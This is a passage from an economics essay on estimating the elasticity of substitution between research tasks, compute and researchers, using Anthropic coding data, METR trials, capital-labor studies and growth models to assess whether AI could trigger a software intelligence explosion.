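| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

If code and other work are perfect complements, they have to rise together. Even if coding took no time, people could only double their other work, so code output could only double. With σ at 0.3, code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become 114 times as fast and people at Anthropic now spend about 17 minutes of an eight-hour day on it. Kwa finds this implausible. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast and that people spend more than 17 percent of their time on it, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

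These two arguments are equivalent. With M at 8 and s₀ at a half, the speed-up multiplied by the new time share must equal 4, so a limit on either implies a limit on the other. The lower bound therefore depends on a single judgment about work at Anthropic, which the company could replace with data by asking its staff what share of their time they spend coding. An answer of 32 percent would put σ at 0.7, and 50 percent would put it at one.

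### Why uplift stays near 2.8

Uplift hardly changes across the table because two effects nearly cancel, as METR explains beside an interactive version of the calculation. If σ is low, an eightfold rise in code requires a very large speed-up, but each extra piece of code adds little. If σ is high, extra code is valuable, but much of the rise comes from people spending more hours on coding, so the speed-up must have been smaller. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on uplift is roughly

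change in ln U ≈ s₀·(1 − s₀)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so uplift stays within 3 percent of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

This is a coincidence of one quarter's data, and it will not last if code output keeps growing. If code output had risen 30-fold, uplift would be 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. With a 100-fold rise, the figures would be 3.8 and 26. The formula for U has the same ceiling as the formula for effective researchers, with s₀ in place of the automated share. With σ at 0.5, faster coding alone can never raise a researcher's output more than fourfold, and an uplift of 2.75 is already most of the way to that limit. Kwa's calculation therefore gives a fairly stable estimate of the uplift from coding tools so far, but future uplift depends heavily on σ.

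### Testing the lower bound

Kwa counts each line of merged code the same as one from before 2025, but AI may write longer code for the same function. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which open-source developers could use AI for some tasks but not for others. The ten developers who did both kinds wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks with AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If that factor applied at Anthropic, the real rise in code output would be 4.4-fold instead of eightfold.

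Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about a factor of two of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the old level, with models that he thinks didn't write much longer code than earlier ones. The same figures also suggest that code had become at most 2.5 times as long by the end of 2025, unless people were getting less done then than before AI. If code has not become longer since, the real rise in output per person is at least 3.2-fold (8/2.5).

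The bound also depends on the assumption that half of pre-AI time went to coding. Kwa chose half because it is roughly the median of the shares that people he asks consider reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The next table shows the lower bound on σ recomputed in two ways, first by ruling out speed-ups above 23 and then by ruling out coding shares below 17 percent.

| Case | Lowest σ if g is at most 23 | Lowest σ if coding takes at least 17% of time | Uplift at σ = 1 |
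|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's assumptions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Real code output rose only 2.5-fold | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 30% of pre-AI time on coding | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 70% of pre-AI time on coding | 0.37 | 0.31 | 4.3 |

The third case follows a comment by Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree with Kwa. Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold and Kwa's argument fails. The table supports him on σ, since a lower bound of 0.09 or 0.21 rules out almost nothing.

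If coding took a smaller share of people's time before AI, the bound is higher, because an eightfold rise is harder to reconcile with the tasks being complements. The uplift is also lower. At σ = 1, uplift is 1.9 if coding took 30 percent of their time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent, so this share matters far more for uplift than σ does.

Kwa's second model accounts for low-value code by dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and letting AI speed up the first much more. In one example, AI makes low-stakes coding 27 times as fast but high-stakes coding only three times as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if low-stakes code took 30 to 90 percent of coding time before AI. But the model assumes that σ between coding and other work is one, so it provides no evidence about that value.

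Some of the new code may be worth even less than this model allows. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and a complete reanalysis of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such code still has a minimum value. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at writing it, and they choose to do that instead of writing core code by hand, then code that would have taken an hour without AI must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour's core code. This holds only if people choose rationally.

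They may not, because coding with AI can be fun, a company may reward visible output, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience. That is a fair point about Anthropic's staff, but it does not rule out the other reasons.

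The resulting error in σ can be large. Suppose σ is 0.3 and coding has become ten times as fast, so the best plan is to spend 17 percent of the day on it. If people spend 40 percent instead because they enjoy it, code output rises eightfold. Someone who knew the time shares from before and after the speedup, and assumed people were optimizing, would estimate a σ of 0.82 and an uplift of 2.8, when the actual uplift would be 1.6.

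The data may also not show how researchers in particular spend their time. Anthropic's figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and it does not separate research code from product code. If most of the rise came from product teams, it would be weak evidence of how researchers trade off coding against choosing experiments. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with a factor of 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. His case for that is stronger than his case for the bound on σ, because AI may also help with other tasks, which would raise uplift further.

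### Three measures of uplift

The value of low-stakes code raises a more general problem, which is that "AI doubled my productivity" can mean three different things. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, separate them:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that people's current tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
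- Uplift in value is the value of what people now produce, divided by the value of what they produced before. This is what U measures.

Uplift in value lies between the other two if people make the best use of their time and value scales with work, so that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the gain from switching to tasks that now take less time. Uplift on new tasks overstates the gain, because people would not have chosen that mix of tasks without AI.

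METR gives an example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, the day's output becomes four documents and eight pull requests. The original tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 percent. The new output would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50 percent. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is the σ = 1 case, it rises by 41 percent.

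The next table keeps the same AI tool and changes σ.

| σ | Documents and pull requests after AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 and 5.3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 and 6.6 | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| 1 | 4 and 8 | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7 and 10.7 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| infinite | 0 and 16 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between uplift on old and new tasks reveals σ, because it shows how far people have changed what they do. A trial that gives people a fixed list of pre-AI tasks cannot reveal σ, however accurately it measures time, because uplift on old tasks is the same in every row. The gap between the three measures widens with larger speed-ups. In METR's second example, AI makes pull requests five times as fast, and the measures are 67, 124 and 200 percent.

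Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when people start doing things they would never have done without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks", as if a Cadillac suddenly cost no more than a Toyota. One author began building personal apps only when AI could produce a working one in a single attempt. AI saved him months of work on each app compared with writing it by hand, but he had never thought one worth even the smaller effort that earlier AI tools required.

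Cadillac tasks make σ look high, because people move time to them as soon as they can be done quickly. We can learn little from this shift about whether more code can make up for a shortage of good decisions, and the shift may stop once people have built all the apps they want. A constant σ cannot describe this pattern. For large time savings, Cunningham recommends tracing the whole demand curve, which shows how much of a task people do depending on how long it takes. He guesses that language models mostly substitute for other work, because he uses them for fact checks and literature reviews that he would otherwise skip. This may be true of how he spends his own time, but it is weak evidence of a high elasticity between the main tasks of research.

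### Speeding up a single task

Most trials of AI tools speed up one task and measure either the time saved or the gain in output. Neither measurement alone is enough to find σ, because the gain in output from a given speed-up depends on σ. In Cunningham's calculations, a fivefold speed-up on tasks that took 10 percent of someone's time raises output by 8.7 percent with perfect complements (σ = 0), 12 percent if σ is 0.5, 17.5 percent if it is 1 and 40 percent if it is 2.

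Measuring total output as well would help only if the experimenter also knew how good people were at the other tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* models this with workers who differ in skill at two tasks and use a tool only if it is better than they are. Suppose a researcher has a skill of 1 at coding and 3 at experimental design, σ is 0.5, and both tasks have equal weight. A tool that raises coding to 3 doubles the researcher's output, from 1.5 to 3, because coding was the bottleneck. An experimenter who assumed equal skill at both tasks would wrongly conclude that the tasks were perfect substitutes, because raising one of two equal skills from 1 to 3 doubles their average.

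A trial can avoid this problem if people choose their own tasks and the experimenter records how they spend their time. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding a small delay to some tasks, such as a CAPTCHA. Randomly assigned delays change how long a task takes without changing people's skills or the quality of the tool. But the effects would be small, so the trial would need many participants. If a delay made coding take 10 percent longer, someone who had spent half their time coding would spend 51.2 percent of it coding if σ were 0.5, and 47.6 percent if σ were 2.

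### Varying staff and compute separately

Time-use data cannot show how well researchers can substitute for research compute, the separate input in Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. The most direct way to find out would be for a laboratory to randomly assign teams to keep their usual resources or to get more researchers, more compute, or both, and then compare how much progress each group makes.

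A is the gain from more researchers, B the gain from more compute, and C the gain from increasing both by the same factor, each measured as a multiple of normal progress. A·B equals C if σ is one, is smaller than C if the inputs are complements, and is larger if they are substitutes. This test works for any weights on the two inputs and any amount of duplicated effort between teams, because C already includes the duplication.

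The size of the increase matters greatly. The table assumes equal weights and a λ of 0.75, so A and B are the same.

| Increase in inputs | A or B, σ = 0.5 | A or B, σ = 1 | A or B, σ = 2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| Tenfold | 1.57 | 2.37 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

Doubling one input produces almost the same result whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Suppose the logarithm of a team's progress has a standard deviation of 0.5, and everything except σ is known. An experiment that doubled the input would need about 900 teams per group to distinguish the two values with the usual statistical reliability, while one that increased it tenfold would need only about ten. No laboratory has 900 comparable teams, so a useful experiment would have to give a few teams far more or far fewer resources than others.

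Ho and Whitfill (2025) proposed part of this design in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They suggested giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. This would show how much compute matters for teams of a given size, but finding σ without further assumptions requires varying staff too. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This would help settle whether useful experiments have to grow with the models, the question on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates disagree. Ho and Whitfill warn that tests at the largest scale require enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

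No laboratory appears to have published such an experiment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and colleagues still listed random variation in staff and compute as ideal new data, and described the experiment as expensive. A 2024 preprint on AI in materials science that people often cite for complementarity between AI and scientists cannot take the place of such an experiment, because MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

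Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. One is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, and to compare A·B with C as before. For example, the reader who guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply output by 1.5, and that doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18, would be describing complements if he expected doubling both to multiply it by more than 1.77. But few managers could guess that precisely, and they have no experience of tenfold changes, for which precision would matter less.

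The other version gives teams random amounts of AI labor instead of extra people. Using it to measure substitution between compute and researchers requires assuming that AI labor affects research in the same way as human labor. But a laboratory could measure the task elasticity directly if it varied AI labor and staff independently, held research compute fixed, and allowed AI to be used for the same tasks in every team. Research compute would also need to be ample, because a shortage could limit experiments and make AI and people look like poor complements.

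## Borrowing a value from the wider economy

Researchers have not been able to estimate σ between research tasks precisely from prices, output and working hours. Many forecasters therefore borrow a value from economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which are based on decades of data. Before borrowing a value, a forecaster should know how economists made those estimates and how well they apply to research done largely by AI.

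### Estimates for capital and labor

Jones and Tonetti rely on three studies to choose a value. The lowest figure comes from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022), who combined thousands of published estimates. The average published estimate is about 0.9, but a negative elasticity makes no sense, so researchers discard results that are too low more readily than results that are too high. The mean falls to 0.3 when Gechert and colleagues correct for this publication bias and favor industry data over comparisons between countries, as well as studies that use firms' demand for both capital and labor. With half of all research tasks automated, the ceiling on research output is about 380 times as high at 0.9 as at 0.3, so a forecast depends heavily on whether one accepts these corrections.

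Oberfield and Raval (2021) measured how the mix of capital and labor in individual American factories varies with local wages. When capital gets cheaper, factories that use a lot of it can cut their prices and attract customers from other factories, so they added this effect to get an elasticity for the whole sector. The sector's elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity inside a factory and the elasticity of customers' demand. In a sector where half the factories spend 20 percent of their costs on capital and the other half spend 40 percent, an elasticity of 0.4 inside each factory and a demand elasticity of 4 give a sector elasticity of 0.57. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. The figure for a single factory would be a better match for a forecast about a single laboratory.

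Young (2025) fitted a nested CES function of capital, labor and intermediate inputs to American industry data and found elasticities of substitution of 0.4 to 0.5. He also estimated that capital became less productive over time, which is odd because machines were improving rapidly. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in American private business since 1950, where the productivity of capital fell by 1.0 percent a year while that of labor rose by 2.3 percent. In their task model, this can happen because automation spreads the same machines over more tasks. If that is right, capital productivity fell because of automation, not because machines got worse.

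Jones and Tonetti treat these factor elasticities as upper bounds on the task elasticity, which they set at 0.3. But an upper bound of 0.3 is equally consistent with a task elasticity of 0.1, and if the right bound is Oberfield and Raval's 0.7, it could be anywhere from zero to 0.7. The estimates are therefore much stronger evidence that tasks are complements than they are for any particular elasticity.

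### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti base a second argument for a low σ on the share of American business income that goes to computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. A falling share for an input that is getting cheaper suggests that it complements other inputs. The fall is especially striking because new tasks for computers would have pushed their share up.

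The size of the fall supports their case less well. The formula for researchers' working hours also applies here, with income shares in place of time shares and the fall in price in place of the speed-up. The next table assumes that computers did the same tasks throughout. It shows the σ implied by a fall in income share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, and the share that an elasticity of 0.3 would have predicted.

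| Fall in the relative price of computing since 2000 | σ that fits the fall in the share | Share predicted by σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| To a tenth | 0.84 | 0.9% |
| To a hundredth | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| To a thousandth | 0.95 | 0.04% |

With σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, computers should by now earn almost nothing. Automation can explain why they earn more. If computing became a hundred times cheaper and σ is 0.3, an increase in the share of tasks done by computers from 2 to 26 percent would produce the observed fall. An elasticity of 0.92 with a fixed set of tasks would also produce it. *GATE* works in the opposite direction, with default settings that take the elasticity as given and use the share of world output spent on computing, about 0.1 percent by the 2000s, to infer that machines could do about 10 percent of tasks. A spending share cannot determine both the elasticity and the automated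 share, so estimating one requires an assumption about the other.

The fall may also have causes unrelated to substitution. It starts from the peak of an investment boom, when many firms bought equipment they turned out not to need. Measured from the pre-boom share of 3.7 percent, the decline is about half as large.

How statisticians calculate the share may matter more. Most firms own their computers and pay no rent for them, so statisticians impute the income, usually as the value of the equipment multiplied by the sum of the interest rate, depreciation and the expected fall in price. Suppose interest is 5 percent and depreciation 30 percent. If computer prices fall by 20 percent a year, the imputed income from a computer worth $100 is $55 a year. If prices fall by 5 percent, it is only $40. Official computer prices fell much more slowly in the 2010s than in the late 1990s. In this example,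 the slower fall would lower the share from 4.3 to 3.1 percent even if firms used computers exactly as before.

Cloud computing could also have contributed, because firms that share machines leave fewer of them idle. If the figures count hardware but not software, some of the missing income may have moved to software. The argument from computers' share is therefore weak evidence for an elasticity of 0.3, but it is still decent evidence against a value well above one, since at σ = 2 a tenfold fall in price would have raised the share from 4.3 to 31 percent.

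### What the forecasting models assume

In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an industry such as farming or car manufacturing. In *GATE*, it is the elasticity between all the labor tasks in the economy, and a Cobb-Douglas function then combines the aggregate of those tasks with capital and natural resources. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* also models tasks across a whole economy. None of these is an elasticity between research tasks, and AI cannot automate research in the current version of *GATE*. *GATE* also restricts σ to values below one in order to study bottlenecks, so a bottleneck in its results is not evidence that one exists.

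The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two elasticities in its model of AI research. One is between different coding tasks, with a default ρ of −2, and the other is between coding labor and experiment compute, with a ρ of about −0.155. Tom Davidson discusses the second kind in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had assumed a ρ of zero between compute and cognitive labor in an earlier report, but now thinks the most likely range is −0.2 to 0. The table converts these values to σ.

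| Model or forecast | σ | What it joins | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | Tasks within an industry | Capital-labor estimates, computers' share of income |
| *GATE* | Below 1, set by the user | Labor tasks across the economy | The model is meant for studying bottlenecks |
| Tadepalli | 0.61, tested from 0 to 0.83 | Research tasks | No direct estimate exists |
| AI Futures Project, coding | 0.33 | Coding tasks | Mainly judgment |
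| AI Futures Project, experiments | 0.87 | Coding labor and experiment compute | Guesses about extreme amounts of labor and compute |
| Davidson's earlier report | 1 | Cognitive labor and research compute | Assumption |
| Davidson's later view | 0.83 to 1 | Cognitive labor and research compute | Judgment about the fastest possible research |

Averaging this column would be a mistake. The AI Futures Project believes, without contradiction, that coding tasks are strong complements, at 0.33, and that coding labor as a whole substitutes fairly well for compute, at 0.87.

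Two models with the same σ can also predict very different gains from better research judgment. In the AI Futures Project's model, coding labor and compute combine to give the number of experiments, and the model multiplies that number by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort, however scarce compute is. In a model with a single quantity of cognitive labor, better judgment counts as more labor, so scarce compute limits its benefit just as it limits the benefit of more code.

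The rows about research rest mostly on imprecise judgment. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the speed-up from unlimited coding labor between 2 and 201 times, with 90 percent confidence. In a CES function with equal weights, those limits correspond to a σ of 0.5 and 0.88. That range is at least as wide as the range of capital-labor estimates the forecasters might have borrowed instead.

### From a twofold change to a thousandfold one

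Davidson wrote his post in reply to researchers at Epoch AI, who had borrowed Oberfield and Raval's value of 0.7 for American manufacturing. They concluded from it that a shortage of compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on fixed hardware. With equal weights and that elasticity, even unlimited cognitive labor could make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum speed-up between 2 and 100 times. He gives several reasons to think AI research belongs near or above the top of this range.

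Davidson's objection to extrapolation is the most damaging. The ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two in the data behind typical estimates, while AI could raise the ratio of cognitive labor to compute by several orders of magnitude. With equal weights on the two inputs, elasticities of 0.5 and 1 give nearly the same output when one input doubles, but the outputs differ sixteenfold when that input grows a thousandfold. Davidson points out that economists chose the CES function largely because its mathematics is convenient, and that nobody has tested it over such a range.

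This is a good reason to distrust a borrowed 0.7, but it does not favor a higher value. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between a laboratory's compute and thinking is 0.5, and the laboratory could also make progress by theory alone, at a five-hundredth of the efficiency. Nobody would rely on theory alone today. With 1,000 times as much thinking, theory alone would match the laboratory's progress from experiments, and with 10,000 times as much it would produce 20 times today's progress. σ would then have risen far above one, and nobody could have seen this in today's data. Davidson argues along similar lines that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that avoids the compute bottleneck.

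σ could just as well fall over time, a possibility Parker Whitfill has raised, though his estimates with Cheryl Wu cover only the recent past. This would happen if AI first took over the work that is easiest to replace. AI progress would then accelerate for a while and "fizzle" once σ dropped below one.

Davidson also bases his argument for a rising σ on historical estimates, which tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because people eventually invent methods suited to the new mix of inputs. AI workers who think quickly might do that in days or weeks instead of decades. In his newer work with Tonetti, however, Jones describes the same adjustment as machines taking over more tasks, while σ between tasks stays at 0.3. A forecaster whose automated share already grows over time would therefore count the adjustment twice by also raising the task elasticity.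 Davidson's argument is stronger for substitution between compute and cognitive labor, where many models leave out such changes in method.

Davidson also objects that economic data describe the effect of adding workers rather than of having better ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, replacing average researchers with excellent ones would alone give a laboratory the maximum speedup that a σ of 0.7 allows for any amount of labor. So either the guess is too high, or better thinking is not equivalent to more labor.

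The second explanation is plausible, because a good researcher can get the same answer from an experiment that uses less compute. Davidson mentions running smaller experiments, stopping the unpromising ones early and optimizing every piece of software, and he doubts that a washing-machine factory has anything comparable. But these savings make compute more productive, which is different from raising σ. If each experiment needs a tenth of the compute, the laboratory can run ten times as many, which raises the ceiling tenfold but doesn't remove it. Davidson suggests that one could account for this by keeping σ as it is and replacing compute with the number of experiments. That seems the better choice, since a forecaster can then ask how far the compute per experiment could fall, which is easier to investigate than σ.

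The obvious reply is that useful experiments have to grow with the models, an assumption that also underlies Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the biggest training runs than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is evidence against near-perfect complements but hardly against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period. If the number of experiments fell to a third and the number of researchers grew 30-fold, then with equal weights, research input would fall by 60 percent at σ = 0.2 but rise by 22 percent at σ = 0.7.

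Davidson also works backwards from the ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could not make progress even ten times as fast on today's hardware, which would rule out any σ below 0.77. He has similar though weaker doubts about a maximum of 30, which would rule out anything below 0.83. These conversions assume that compute and labor have equal weights today. More generally, if compute accounts for a share s of research costs and a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the maximum speed-up with compute fixed is

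s^(−σ/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.71, which gives the sixfold limit, the maximum is 5.7 if s is a half, 56 if it is a fifth and 1.7 if it is four fifths. OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on salaries and research compute would put s at 59 percent and the maximum at 3.8. One reader of Davidson's post made the same point by imagining a company with today's compute but only one, very slow, employee. That employee could also assume equal weights and conclude that no number of geniuses would speed up research more than sixfold, although real laboratories have done far better than that.

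So deriving σ from a belief about the maximum speed-up requires a figure for compute's present share. The choice of σ within Davidson's own range also matters more than he suggests. He says that values between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until cognitive labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor gives a speed-up of 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1. A hundred-thousandfold increase gives 20 and 316, respectively.

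### Remote work and a hidden bottleneck

Some forecasters borrow a value far above one. In a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett asked what would happen to the American economy if AI could do everything that people can do from home. He had a language model classify the tasks in a government database of occupations, and it labeled 34 percent of them as doable remotely. He used two values for the elasticity between remote and other work, 0.5 and 10, and considers 10 more likely. If AI multiplied remote work by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced people found other work, output would roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

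Barnett based his value of 10 mainly on evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers suddenly began working from home, yet output fell by only about 9 percent, and part of that fall was because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting a CES function to data since 2008 gave him a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He also considered the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. He regards his value of 0.5, a common assumption for food and other goods, as a pessimistic limit.

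However, the pandemic data show that one task can be done in two places, not whether more of one task can make up for less of another. An accountant working from home, for example, was still doing accounts. A critic who published a reply to Barnett added that the tasks that moved home were the ones best suited to it, and that government stimulus kept output up. The critic also doubts that 0.5 is a lower limit, because estimates of substitution between different industries' products are often much closer to zero.

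Barnett accepts that output may have held up because people can do most tasks at home, not because remote work replaces other work. He argues that automating remote work would have a very large effect either way, but the size of that effect would differ enormously between the two cases. At a σ of 10, with 34 percent of tasks remote, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 300-fold. If 60 percent of tasks are remote but σ is 0.5, output can rise at most 4.4-fold, even if half of the displaced people move to other work.

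The critic's main objection would apply even if the estimate of 10 were accurate. A σ for the whole economy is a weighted average of many elasticities, like the one for factories and their customers, and the weights change as remote work grows. In one of the critic's examples, with accounting firms and bricklaying firms, σ starts at about 10, but output never exceeds 2.3 times its initial level.

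Three tasks are enough to see how this happens. Suppose a hospital offers video consultations, consultations in person and surgery, and spends a third of its budget on each. The two kinds of consultation replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 13.2. Consultations and surgery are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. Doctors who work in person can move freely between consultations and surgery. An economist who compares only remote work with work in person would at first measure

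σ = ¾·13.2 + ¼·0.5 ≈ 10

Now AI multiplies the number of video consultations, while the number of doctors working in person stays the same. The table compares the hospital's output with the forecast of an economist who assumes σ stays at 10.

| Video consultations | Forecast with σ fixed at 10 | Actual output | σ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
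| 100 | 31 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 296 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

After a doubling, the forecast is off by less than one percent, so even excellent data from this period would seem to confirm it. As video consultations become plentiful, doctors move from in-person consultations to surgery. By the time there are ten times as many video consultations, practically all of these doctors have moved, and the only substitution left is between consultations and surgery, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output can never exceed six times its starting level, or three times if the doctors who gave consultations cannot operate.

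A research laboratory could easily have the same structure. AI might run simulations that replace bench experiments, while people still choose which questions to study. A study of the laboratory's first years would find that AI and human work are very close substitutes, because most of the change in that period would be simulations replacing experiments. The elasticity between experiments and the choice of questions would barely affect that estimate, but it would determine how much progress the laboratory could eventually make.

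## Using the estimate in a growth projection

In the calculations so far, the amount of AI work and the automated share were inputs. In a growth model, both depend on earlier research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers and let AI do more of the tasks, and the extra work then produces better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough, it leads to a software intelligence explosion. The value of σ can determine whether that happens, but in some models it hardly matters.

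In their influential paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as a form of automation. The share of tasks that is automated follows a schedule set outside the model. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, the tasks left to people can hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

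Complements lead to this result because AI's share of cost falls as AI work grows relative to human work. The growth rate of research input is an average of the growth rates of AI work and human work, weighted by their shares of cost. Suppose that AI can do half the tasks, σ is 0.5, AI work doubles every year and the staff stays the same size. When the amounts of AI and human work are equal, research input grows at 35 percent a year. When there is ten times as much AI work as human work, AI's share of cost is 9 percent and research input grows at 6 percent a year. At a hundred times, it grows at 0.7 percent a year.

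Growth can still continue without full automation if the automated share of tasks keeps rising. With σ at 0.5, if AI took over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling would rise by 23 percent a year, even though people would always have some tasks left. A projection therefore depends on both σ and how fast the human share shrinks.

### Explosive growth with fixed compute

Whitfill and Wu avoid the question of the automated share by assuming that AI can already replace researchers completely. Research compute (K_res), inference compute (K_inf) and the number of people (H) stay fixed, and only the quality of algorithms, A, can change:

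dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K_res, H + A·K_inf/c)^λ

The second input to F is cognitive labor. Each AI researcher needs an amount c of compute. As algorithms improve, AI researchers soon outnumber human researchers, and cognitive labor then grows in proportion to A. Research compute has weight γ in F, and σ is a factor elasticity.

If σ is below one, F levels off at γ^(1/ρ)·K_res, because fixed research compute limits output no matter how much cognitive labor is added. If σ equals one, F is K_res^γ times cognitive labor to the power 1 − γ. If σ is above one, the compute term becomes negligible and F grows in proportion to A. Substituting each result into the equation gives the three conditions.

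| σ | F eventually grows like | dA/dt eventually grows like | Explosive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | a constant | A^φ | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | A^(1−γ) | A^(φ + (1−γ)λ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | A | A^(φ+λ) | φ + λ > 1 |

Growth is explosive when m, the exponent on A, exceeds one, because the growth rate then rises with A. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at rate g, it becomes infinite after 1/[(m − 1)·g] years. For algorithms that initially improve at a rate of one doubling a year, that takes 14 years if m is 1.1 and 3 years if m is 1.5.

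The condition for complements, φ above one, is very hard to meet. It would mean that every discovery made the next proportional improvement easier, so a fixed human team could set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu call this fairly implausible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical evidence from agriculture to semiconductors puts φ well below one, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past ideas alone do not sustain an acceleration.

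When φ is below one, the other two conditions are easier to compare using the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The substitutes case requires r above 1, and the Cobb-Douglas case requires r above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if compute has a weight of one half. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Three of the four exceed the threshold for substitutes, but none exceeds the Cobb-Douglas threshold of 2.

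These conditions describe what happens eventually. At any given moment, progress accelerates if cognitive labor's share of research cost is above 1/r, and that share changes over time. The next table shows two laboratories from the point when AI does practically all the thinking, with compute and cognitive labor starting at equal shares of research cost.

| σ between research compute and cognitive labor | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 3 |
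|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Progress slows from the start | Speeds up until cognitive labor has doubled |
| 0.7 | Slows from the start | Speeds up until cognitive labor has grown fivefold |
| 0.9 | Slows from the start | Speeds up until cognitive labor has grown 512-fold |
| 1 | Slows from the start | Speeds up without end |
| 2 | Slows until cognitive labor has grown 25-fold, then speeds up | Speeds up without end |

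With high returns, an elasticity (σ) of 0.9 could permit an enormous acceleration that later fades, while an elasticity of 2 with low returns permits an explosion that begins with a slowdown. A forecaster who checks only whether σ is above or below one would misjudge the first few years in both cases.

The conditions also assume that λ stays constant as the number of AI researchers grows explosively. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because extra researchers help only if a laboratory can divide the work into useful parts and recombine the results. If φ is 0.5, for example, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.4 turns an explosion into a slowdown, even with σ above one. The article still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, though probably a later one.

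### When the automated share keeps rising

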